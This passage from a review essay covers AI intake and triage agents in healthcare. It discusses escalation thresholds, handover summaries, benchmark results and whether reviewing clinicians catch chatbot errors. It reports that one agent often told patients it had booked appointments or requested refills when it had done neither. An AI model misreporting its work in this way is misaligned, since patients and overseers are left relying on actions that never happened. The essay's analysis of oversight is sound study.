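False alarms also make reviewers less attentive. At a threshold of 2%, 49 of every 50 borderline patients have nothing serious, and someone who has just read 49 harmless cases may skim the next. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious condition. One system sends 50 patients for review, including eight of the ten, and alert reviewers spot 95% of those, or 7.6 on average. A more cautious system sends 200 patients, including nine of the ten, but tired reviewers spot only 75% of those, or about 6.8, so it protects fewer people. Zheng and colleagues measured the trade-off between missed escalations and false alarms, but not the effect on reviewers. When they combined their word rules with the models' decisions, missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, while false alarms rose from at most 2% of the cases that needed no escalation to between 7% and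 17%.

Some escalations that look like false alarms are correct. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that sorts readings from patients monitored at home. Two physicians examined the 17 cases where the agent and the majority of human reviewers disagreed most, and after discussion they judged none of the agent's escalations excessive. Seventeen cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a service that counts every disagreement as an error may train its agent to miss the same cases its staff miss.

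### Live transfers, queues and instructions

Three quite different events can all count as an escalation.

- In a live transfer, a human joins while the patient is still on the line or in the chat. The human can ask further questions and will notice if the patient stops replying.
- In a queued review, the case joins a list and somebody reads it later. This suits a rash that is slowly spreading but could be disastrous for a stroke.
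- With a bare instruction such as "call 911", no human receives the case, and the service may never learn whether the patient called.

An instruction is still the best choice when the patient needs an ambulance, because waiting for a clinic nurse would waste time. But the patient has to carry it out, and someone who is confused, alone or worried about the cost may not. A conditional instruction is weaker still, because the patient also has to judge whether it applies, as the patient with heart disease and a "tight" chest had to do. For a suicidal patient, a live transfer has a clear advantage over a telephone number, because the patient may not be able to make the call.

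A queue creates a gap in responsibility because the agent has finished its task, the clinician does not yet know about the patient, and the patient believes that somebody is dealing with their case. One way to close the gap is to treat the handover as incomplete until a named person accepts the patient. If nobody accepts within a set time, the system alerts someone else and contacts the patient again. The time limit should depend on how quickly the suspected condition could do harm.

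In tests by Vatanparvar and colleagues, the weakest agent, based on Qwen3-Next-80B, often told patients that it had booked an appointment or requested a refill when it had done neither. If an agent falsely reported a handover in the same way, the patient could wait indefinitely for a call that nobody planned to make, without anyone noticing. A chatbot should therefore tell a patient that their case has been handed over only after the clinic's system confirms that it has arrived.

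Patients waiting for a clinician need to know who has their case, whether that person has read it, when to expect a reply and what to do if none comes. A message to someone with stomach pain might read, "Call an ambulance if you faint or the pain becomes severe. I've sent your answers to the duty nurse, who hasn't read them yet. She should ring you by 10 pm. If she doesn't, ring the out-of-hours line." The emergency advice comes first in case the patient stops reading. "A clinician will review your case" is shorter but could easily reassure a patient who should be watching for danger signs.

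### Patients who interrupt

On the telephone, a patient can interrupt the agent before it gives safety advice. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, tested this with simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery. An LLM played the patient and interrupted at chosen points. The agent then continued from a transcript that left out anything it had not yet said, as in many voice systems. The team ran 1,360 trials in text with four models, with reasoning modes switched off because a caller will not wait several seconds for each reply.

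The table shows how often each model failed to ask the full question about eye redness or to give all the required advice about sensitivity to light. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

| What the patient does | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "no" before the question is finished | 40.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Mentions another symptom during the question | 0% | 23.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
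| Says "okay, thanks" during the advice | 23.3% | 73.3% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Changes the subject during the advice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without interruptions, failures were rare, with at most 4 in 30 for the advice. When the patient changed the subject, every model answered the new question and never returned to what it had left out. A prompt telling the models to resume after an interruption barely helped, as three still failed in all ten trials and the fourth in nine. With that prompt, Claude and Gemini recovered much more often if the patient began with "I'm sorry to interrupt", which patients who are frightened or in pain are unlikely to say. The other two models improved little or not at all.

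The 100% failure rate is a worst case. Ellis and colleagues also reviewed 35 real calls handled by a voice agent and found 27 overlaps in parts that mattered for safety, spread over 20 calls. Only three were changes of subject, but seventeen were of the "okay, thanks" kind, which caused failure rates from 23.3% to 100% in the simulation. A trial also counted as a failure if the model left out any required point, so not every failure would have endangered a patient.

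Ellis and colleagues suggest keeping a separate list of everything the call must cover and crossing off each item only once the agent has said it. They have not tested this, but it addresses the cause more directly than a prompt does, because the model has no record of the advice it lost.

### Tests of whole conversations

PatientAgentBench, which Amazon released in July 2026, tests whether agents recognise danger while doing routine tasks. A simulated patient talks to an agent that can book appointments, request refills, message a doctor or queue the patient for a video visit. The agent cannot connect the patient to emergency services, so in an emergency it can only tell the patient what to do. Ten models each handled 1,200 scenarios of up to 15 turns. Two LLMs scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six aspects of quality, with 3 as the pass mark. The table gives the pass rates for the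 two aspects closest to escalation.

| Model | Triage | Clinical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32% | 56% |

Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. Most triage failures occurred when models recommended a level of care before asking enough questions, particularly when a patient with a complicated history wanted something routine such as a refill. Triage scores were lowest with patients who were sceptical, terse or inclined to play symptoms down. GPT-5.5's score varied by up to 0.79 points on the five-point scale depending on the patient's personality.

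The most common safety failure was recognising suicidal thoughts without giving a crisis line number. The best models did this only rarely, but it accounted for nearly all of their worst safety scores. Vatanparvar and colleagues argue that software should supply crisis information automatically rather than leave it to the model. That would fix the omission when the system has recognised the risk. For patients who only hint at suicide, something would still have to trigger the message, unless every conversation included it.

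The two judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also took the top two places overall. Eight clinicians checked 75 conversations, and the judges' triage scores were within one point of the clinicians' in 84% of them. The judges were about half a point stricter on triage and nearly a point stricter on safety, so clinicians might have passed more conversations. But conversations that gave the agent little to assess received a 4 by default, which raises the pass rates.

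In *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026), nine models, nearly all from 2025, held 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients. LLM judges scored the models from 1 to 4 on up to 105 aspects of a consultation. Three of these aspects bear directly on handover: recognising urgency, advising patients with red flags to see a human, and expressing the right amount of doubt. GPT-5, one of the strongest models, averaged roughly 3 out of 4, or 60% to 70% of the available range, across the wider group of scores for patient safety and care.

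Despite its size, MedPI provides limited evidence about escalation. Most of its patients wanted to discuss a long-term condition such as asthma, lupus or depression, so the models may have had few emergencies to recognise. Only six patients were pregnant and none was under 21, so MedPI barely tests the usual limits on scope, such as pregnancy and age. All the judges were Gemini 2.5 models, and Fajardo and colleagues did not compare the judges' scores with those of clinicians.

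### Escalation rates in a live service

Hippocratic AI has published escalation rates from real calls to and from Polaris. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 0.77% of connected calls needed a human in August 2025, down from 3.40% in June, when an earlier version was in use. The August figure includes the 0.26% of calls that needed an immediate transfer, so about two-thirds of the escalations were for review within 24 hours. The rates do not measure how long patients waited.

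The company attributes the fall to fewer unnecessary transfers, but the escalation rate would also fall if the system missed more emergencies. The reported rate of escalation errors fell too, from 0.32% to 0.07%, which supports the company's explanation.

But if the 0.07% error rate is a share of all calls, the system could still miss a sizeable share of the patients who need a human, because so few calls do. Of 10,000 calls, the system would escalate 77 and make seven escalation errors. If all seven were missed escalations, it would miss seven of the 84 patients who needed a human, or one in twelve. If all seven were false alarms, it would miss nobody. Reviewers working for the company classed every error as harmless. Many Polaris calls concern appointments, insurance or routine follow-up, so a service for people with new symptoms would probably escalate far more often.

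## How does the case reach the clinician, and what gets lost?

When an agent hands over a patient, the clinician usually gets a written summary of a conversation she wasn't part of. The summary can read smoothly even when it leaves something out. Google has published an unusually full account of one system that prepares cases this way.

### How g-AMIE prepares a case

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It takes a patient's history but leaves all individualised medical advice to a physician, who reviews the case after the conversation has ended (asynchronous review). That advice covers diagnosis and recommendations about treatment, tests, referrals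 and lifestyle. g-AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced.

The interview has three phases.

1. g-AMIE takes a general history. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it has learned and decides whether to keep asking. It moves on when it has enough for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a limit on turns.
2. It tests that differential diagnosis with targeted questions and revises the list after each answer.
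3. It reads its summary back to the patient, asks whether anything is wrong or missing, and invites questions. It then explains that a physician will receive the conversation.

A second agent screens every reply before the patient sees it, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may supply one. If the screening agent finds advice, it revises the reply, but no more than three times, so that the patient doesn't wait too long. To test the screening, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations, and the agent's classifications matched the final labels 95.96% of the time. This figure may overstate the agent's accuracy, because the three students agreed with one another on only 80% of turns and the team based the final labels on the two who agreed most.

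A third agent then writes a SOAP note, a format that the physician Lawrence Weed devised and doctors widely use. Each letter in the name stands for one of the note's four sections. The entries below show what a careful agent might have written for the hypothetical woman with the numb hand.

| Section | What it contains | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports | Dizzy; hand "keeps going to sleep" |
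| Objective | Measurements, examination findings and test results | Home blood pressure 168/95 |
| Assessment | Differential diagnosis, with reasons | Possible stroke |
| Plan | Next steps | Emergency department now |

g-AMIE writes the Subjective and Objective sections first, from the transcript. It then works out the Assessment and Plan from the transcript and those finished sections, and finally drafts a message to the patient from everything it has. This order encourages the model to base its diagnosis on organised facts. But if the first step drops a symptom, the later steps start from an incomplete list, even though the model can still see the transcript.

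The physician reviews all this in the "clinician cockpit", a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. The chief complaint is at the top, with the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis or plan until the physician has decided.

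### A patient with burning stomach pain

In one of the printed examples, g-AMIE's check of its summary reveals a symptom that its earlier questions missed. An actor plays a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain who has vomited twice in the past week. g-AMIE asks about her meals, weight, medicines and family, then reads back its summary and asks whether it has missed anything. She then mentions for the first time that her vomit looked as if it had coffee grounds in it, a sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby, and points out that g-AMIE hadn't asked. A nurse practitioner who interviewed the same character did ask about blood, and also learned of black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding.

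g-AMIE told her that the coffee grounds could be a sign of something significant and that a doctor would decide what to do and email her. It could hardly have said more. Its definition of advice makes no exception for emergencies, so a strict reading forbids it to send a bleeding patient to hospital. The draft plan called for an urgent endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera), and the reviewing physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned or other danger signs appeared. Had the physician opened the case the next morning, the patient would have spent the night without that warning. A real service would need an emergency rule that overrides the ban on advice.

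She had also said she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed, but g-AMIE left the ibuprofen out of the summary it read back, and she didn't correct the omission. The draft plan and the message both listed spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol as things to avoid, but not ibuprofen. Reading the summary back recovered the fact that frightened her, but she had no particular reason to think her headache tablets mattered.

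### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same patient three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 clinicians in each of the two human groups had to follow the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and write their own SOAP notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews, and another 19 rated the results.

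| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Raters judged overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

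None of g-AMIE's interviews "definitely" contained advice, compared with 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% of those by physicians. The 5% amounts to one interview. Only one rater judged each interview, and it isn't always clear what counts as advice. For example, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which was arguably a recommendation.

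Each scenario came with a checklist of ten red-flag questions. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues argue that even a very good clinician would not ask all ten, and nobody has set a pass mark. But g-AMIE left more than a third of the questions unasked, and a reviewer cannot find those answers in the transcript.

The correct diagnosis was on g-AMIE's list in 91.7% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that powers g-AMIE, also scored the diagnoses against the answer key, so the accuracy figures call for some caution. But the independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's differential diagnoses higher, so biased scoring is unlikely to explain its whole lead. Plans were much weaker than diagnoses in every group. g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the recommended next steps, compared with 32.9% and 34.1% for the two clinician groups.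 All three groups failed to recommend a needed escalation more often than they recommended an unnecessary one.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. A clinic would save less if many patients then needed a call. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much wordier. Physicians interviewed afterwards found the editing mentally demanding and wanted bullet points instead of long paragraphs.

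The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of 60 cases (21.7%) and better in only four. Regression towards the mean may partly explain this, since a nearly perfect list has little room to improve. Reviewers also shortened the notes, often by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and may have had a different use for the notes in mind than the raters did. Some valuable changes, such as adding a warning or removing an invented fact, were hard to score. The result is therefore weak evidence that review made patients less safe, but it is a good reason not to assume that a physician's approval makes a diagnosis better.

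Google's Stutz and Harris (2025) warn in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the set-up used to compare AMIE with clinicians probably underestimates the clinicians significantly. None of the clinicians had trained for this set-up, and doctors learn to reason towards a diagnosis while questioning patients, so a ban on mentioning the diagnosis may have disrupted their interviews. The team also didn't test clinicians who had AI help with their notes. The trial is better evidence that an agent can write a usable note while withholding advice than that it takes a better history than a doctor. All the patients were actors with prepared answers, although a version of AMIE has since interviewed real patients before clinic visits.

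### Facts that never reach the transcript

A fact can go missing because the agent never asked about it or because the summary left out the answer. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* that these failures need different corrections. Improving the summary can fix only the second.

The first kind of loss can be large. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people play patients in 66 primary care cases and counted how many checklist items each chatbot asked about. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, covered 72.3% on average with detailed instructions and its reasoning mode on. With brief instructions and no reasoning, coverage fell to little more than half, about the same as for Ubie's commercial symptom checker, accessed in August 2025. The team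 capped each conversation with the model at 15 turns, so a longer interview might have covered more.

An agent can also raise the right topic and then drop it. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, by then an old model, with six mental health clinicians who interviewed the same simulated patients. GPT-4o found more of the relevant background facts than the clinicians did, and it identified a safety concern in nine of its ten interviews, compared with three of their six. But it obtained useful detail about the concern in only three of those nine, compared with two of the clinicians' three. In six interviews, the patient disclosed something worrying and GPT-4o changed the subject. When one patient admitted to getting "tired of everything sometimes", GPT-4o next asked about concentration. When a patient deflected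 in a similar way with one of the clinicians, the clinician asked questions for six turns, the last about means of self-harm.

An accurate summary of GPT-4o's interview would include that the patient was tired of everything and had no plan to act on it, but nothing about access to pills or a weapon. These numbers are tiny, and an LLM played the patients, but a study with real people had similar results. In *Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024), 33 patients at a Canadian walk-in clinic chatted with either GPT-4 or medical professionals posing as a chatbot in the summer of 2023. The professionals asked more follow-up questions, and patients found those conversations more thorough.

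Human note-takers lose complaints as well. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency-department patients in which the patient's description of the chief complaint did not match the physician's in 32.6% of cases. Patients reported a median of two symptoms, and physicians recorded a median of one. Some physicians were probably right to put the more urgent problem first, but an agent that also records the second symptom has an advantage over them.

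### What a summary leaves out

Researchers have seldom checked AI intake summaries line by line against the conversations behind them, so the most useful error rates come from summaries of text that clinicians had already written. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original notes. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), 47% of the summaries omitted something clinically relevant and 42% contained invented information. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, so the 47% is not the share of patients in danger, although a low average can still include a serious omission.

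Newer work suggests that a careful search will find omissions in almost any summary. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that searches a patient's record for facts missing from an LLM's summary of a hospital stay. Two clinicians checked its ten best candidates for each of 25 summaries, and both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of them. They often disagreed about what counted as an omission, because what belongs in a summary is partly a matter of judgement. At least one of them accepted 141 of the 250 candidates, but both accepted only 71.

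Developers often use a second LLM to check a note, but this method is weak at catching omissions. In the same test, a checking system built on GPT-5-mini found an omission that both clinicians confirmed in only 12 of the 25 summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls the problem "omission blindness". A checker that compares sentences in the note with their source has no sentence to check when something is left out.

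In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on an AI tool's summaries of real charts. They liked the tool overall, but they too reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

Studies of intake mostly report clinicians' ratings of the summaries, which can be favourable even when many small details are missing. *PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes a voice agent built on GPT-4o that condensed 30 simulated interviews into summaries of about 150 words. Ten physicians rated the summaries 3.88 out of 5 for comprehensiveness and tended to find the longer ones more useful. In a pilot that Sorin and Klang describe, 31 patients or caregivers gave histories to ChatGPT-4 while waiting in a children's emergency department. Physicians rated those summaries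 well but noticed that details of previous visits were missing.

Negative findings are easy to leave out of a summary because they seem to add no information. For the woman with the numb hand, "no weakness in the face or arm" would affect the urgency as much as most symptoms would. If the summary does not mention weakness, the doctor cannot tell whether she denied it, the agent did not ask, or she answered and the summary left it out. Sorin and Klang recommend that a summary list the unanswered questions and never record a symptom as denied unless the patient denied it. g-AMIE partly meets this recommendation. It has to write "N/A" for any subsection the transcript does not cover, and its note on the woman with stomach pain stated that the severity was "not specified", but neither entry shows whether anyone had asked.

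### What a summary adds

When an interview doesn't cover a topic, LLMs tend to fill the gap with a plausible "no". Shi and colleagues counted the answers on an intake form about topics that had never come up in the interview. They found 21 across GPT-4o's ten interviews and five across the clinicians' six, so GPT-4o had about two and a half times as many per interview. All of these answers were negatives, and all but one of GPT-4o's were correct.

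That success rate makes guessing "no" look safer than it is. Most patients do not have most problems, so the guess is usually right, and a reviewer who checks a few such entries will come to trust them. But it is wrong for the patients who do have the problem, and the question is meant to identify them.

Summaries can also change the meaning of the information they keep. The first example in this table is hypothetical and comes from Sorin and Klang. The others come from other kinds of clinical summary, and are either real errors or inferences that raters objected to.

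| Text summarised | Original meaning | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Intake conversation | "I think this is anxiety" | Symptoms caused by anxiety |
| Call between two doctors | A drug was under consideration | The patient had received the drug |
| Call between two doctors | Confusion in a patient with cirrhosis | Hepatic encephalopathy |
| Hospital chart | Moderate narrowing of the aortic valve | Severe narrowing |
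| Primary care record | Metformin dose raised because the patient tolerated it | Dose raised because the diabetes was getting worse |

The two calls come from *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, which covers 31 summaries of calls about patients with heart attacks. It is about the closest evidence available on AI in a real handover between clinicians. Two of the 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order, which can matter a good deal when treatment depends on when the pain began. The valve error comes from the physicians who commented on AI chart summaries, and the metformin error from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*.

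Most of these changes make the text sound more certain than its source. Hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure) may have been the right diagnosis for the patient with cirrhosis, but the raters objected because nobody on the call had mentioned it. A doctor who reads the term in a handover will reasonably assume that a colleague examined the patient and made the diagnosis, and may not look for another cause of the confusion.

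The anxiety example is probably the most dangerous for intake. The patient with heart disease and a tight chest had written "my anxiety" and asked whether anxiety was the cause. A summary reading "chest tightness due to anxiety" would present that question to the doctor as a diagnosis, though no clinician had made one. Sorin and Klang advise keeping the patient's own words and recording a suspected cause as the patient's concern.

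Personal details also tend to disappear. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports that AI summaries of conversations with patients captured personal and emotional information less well than human-written ones, and more often contained unsupported facts. A model may treat "I live alone" as background, even though it helps determine whether someone who might be having a stroke can safely wait at home.

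Clinicians misremember and misreport too, so these errors need to be compared with theirs. In the comparison of primary care summaries, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. Vedadi and colleagues put g-AMIE's rate of invented facts at 12.5%, compared with 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for physicians. So AI summaries are not obviously less accurate than human ones. But a human author has a practical advantage, because a puzzled colleague can ring her and ask what the patient looked like or how worried she was.

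### When the note suggests a diagnosis

A diagnosis in the summary also influences how the doctor reads the rest of it. In one of g-AMIE's cases, the system missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, the typical sign of cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). It then argued that cholecystitis was less likely because this pain was supposedly absent. The reasoning was sound, so a reviewer could have found the mistake only by comparing the note with the transcript.

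Leaving the diagnosis out would remove this influence, but the reviewer would also lose a list that contained the right diagnosis in 91.7% of g-AMIE's cases. A compromise is to show the patient's account and the unanswered questions before the diagnosis. SOAP notes roughly follow this order, but g-AMIE's screen also shows a draft message to the patient beside the note. That message names the likely conditions, so a busy physician could easily read the conclusion first. Experiments would be needed to measure how often this misleads reviewers.

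### Comparison with human handovers

Doctors and nurses have their own formats for handing over a patient. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Vedadi and colleagues call it the dominant handover format and cite evidence that its routine use improves patient safety. I-PASS, which many hospitals use at shift changes, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the person taking over restates the case in their own words.

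| What the receiver needs | SBAR | I-PASS | g-AMIE's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| How urgent the case is | In the opening statement | In the first item | No separate field |
| What to do if the patient gets worse | Possibly in the recommendation | In its own item | Only if the plan or message includes it |
| A check that she has understood | Not part of the format | She repeats the case back | She edits and approves |
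| The original conversation | Not included | Not included | Beside the note |

A SOAP note is a record that suits a physician with time to reach a decision, while SBAR is for a colleague who may have to act at once. A good SBAR message about the woman with the numb hand might begin, "Possible stroke, nobody has seen her yet, please ring her now." In a SOAP note, the doctor would read about her dizziness, medicines and blood pressure before reaching the plan. From the chief complaint at the top of g-AMIE's screen, the physician can see what is wrong but not necessarily how soon to act.

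All ten doctors who helped to design the screen, however, preferred SOAP notes for handovers because the format matched their training. An agent could keep that format and still flag urgency by putting one line about it above the note, which would add very little reading. That line would be wrong, though, if the agent had misread "sleep" as tiredness.

Human handovers also work partly because the receiver can ask questions. g-AMIE's reviewers could read the transcript but could not question the agent or write to the patient for a missing fact. A phone call to ask about arm weakness, for example, would have been more useful than another paragraph in the note. The reviewers could only send the message or request a full follow-up consultation. In interviews, they asked for more options, including phoning the patient, ordering tests and arranging emergency care.

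The transcript lets g-AMIE's reviewers see the patient's own words, which the SBAR and I-PASS handover formats don't offer, but it helps only if they read it. Sorin and Klang suggest letting the clinician check an unclear phrase against the patient's own answer without reading the whole conversation.

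## Do reviewing clinicians catch the chatbot's errors?

Clinics that install an intake agent usually rely on a clinician to correct its mistakes. This works only if the clinician reads what the agent wrote, judges the case independently, notices the error and can still act in time. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that the clinician also needs the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. Clinics can't assume that clinicians will even read the transcripts, because clinicians in a study of AMIE with real patients left transcripts unread.

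Few experiments have tested how well clinicians catch errors in intake summaries. Most of the evidence comes from studies of physicians checking a suggested diagnosis, a draft message or a scan.

### Physicians who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports the most direct test of independent judgement. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, as well as their usual references. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. A random half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

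| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, reasoning scores there fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

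The trial had no group without AI, so the result for physicians given the altered advice combines the effect of losing a helpful suggestion with the effect of getting a misleading one. Other experiments suggest that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

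Clinicians may miss more errors once an AI system has earned their trust on easy cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A clinician who has approved a hundred good intake summaries is in a similar position when the first bad one arrives. A tool in clinical use would have to be wrong less often than the one in the experiment, but rarer errors could easily make clinicians less watchful.

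Seniority therefore seems to help but not to solve the problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also reports that training level had a strong protective effect in breast imaging, though it studied only 20 residents. A clinic that has its most junior staff review intake reports is probably choosing the people most likely to accept an incorrect report.

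### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

Clinicians may find it easier to make mistakes when approving a finished text than when making a diagnosis. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, most of the physicians missed critical mistakes. They did not necessarily miss most of the mistakes, but a single serious error is enough to harm the patient who receives it.

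Review works much better for some kinds of error than for others. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, and a clinician checking a note of her own consultation can remember what the patient said. A doctor reviewing an intake summary has neither advantage. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

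A clinician who thinks independently can also reach the same wrong answer as the agent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients in April and May 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and produced suggestions. The doctor could see them in 140 consultations, chosen at random, but not in the other 120. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

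The assistant helped overall. After statistical adjustment, doctors who could see its suggestions included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors who could not. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see it and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −3 to 37 percentage points.

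The 40% deserves as much attention as the 57%, because automation bias cannot explain why a doctor agrees with a suggestion she has not seen. Some of the agreement arose because the cases were deliberately difficult, but the assistant also had only the information that the doctor's questions had brought out. If she never asked about weight loss, neither of them could take it into account. With an intake agent, the clinician instead depends on the agent's questions, because she starts from the answers they produced. If two opinions are based on the same incomplete history, they are not independent, even if the second person thinks carefully.

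Some trials report far lower rates of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's advice in 0.6% of observations. Only 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. Both percentages include the many observations in which the AI was presumably right. If the 29 matches in the Spanish study were also counted as a share of all assisted consultations, the rate would be 21% instead of 57%. A rate across all cases indicates how much harm to expect from a particular tool, but to judge the reviewers, a clinic needs to know what share of the wrong outputs they accept.

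### Alerts that dispatchers didn't follow

Clinicians can also fail by trusting a machine too little. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. A machine-learning model, of an older kind than today's chatbots, analysed calls and updated its estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly showed or withheld an alert to the dispatcher.

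The analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Recognising the arrest took them about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert appeared roughly 20 seconds before they recognised it. With alerts, they missed 22 arrests that the system had flagged on their screens.

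The trial had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised so many of these arrests that the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. Dispatchers who received alerts also had good reason to distrust them during a call, because 82% were false. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent a full cardiac-arrest response to another 1,519 calls, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, which a health service might well accept.

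Doctors at the same clinic might both approve a calm, well-written summary without checking it and dismiss an urgent flag because most urgent flags turn out to be false alarms. The dispatchers had the caller on the line and could act immediately. A doctor who opens an overnight summary in the morning may correctly suspect a stroke, but the patient has already gone hours without treatment.

### How many errors remain after review

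An invented example puts these failures together. An agent errs in 5% of cases. Clinicians read 75% of its reports, catch 60% of the errors in those they read, and spoil 1% of the correct reports they read. Of 10,000 reports:

- 500 contain an error. Clinicians read 375 of these and correct 225, which leaves 275 wrong.
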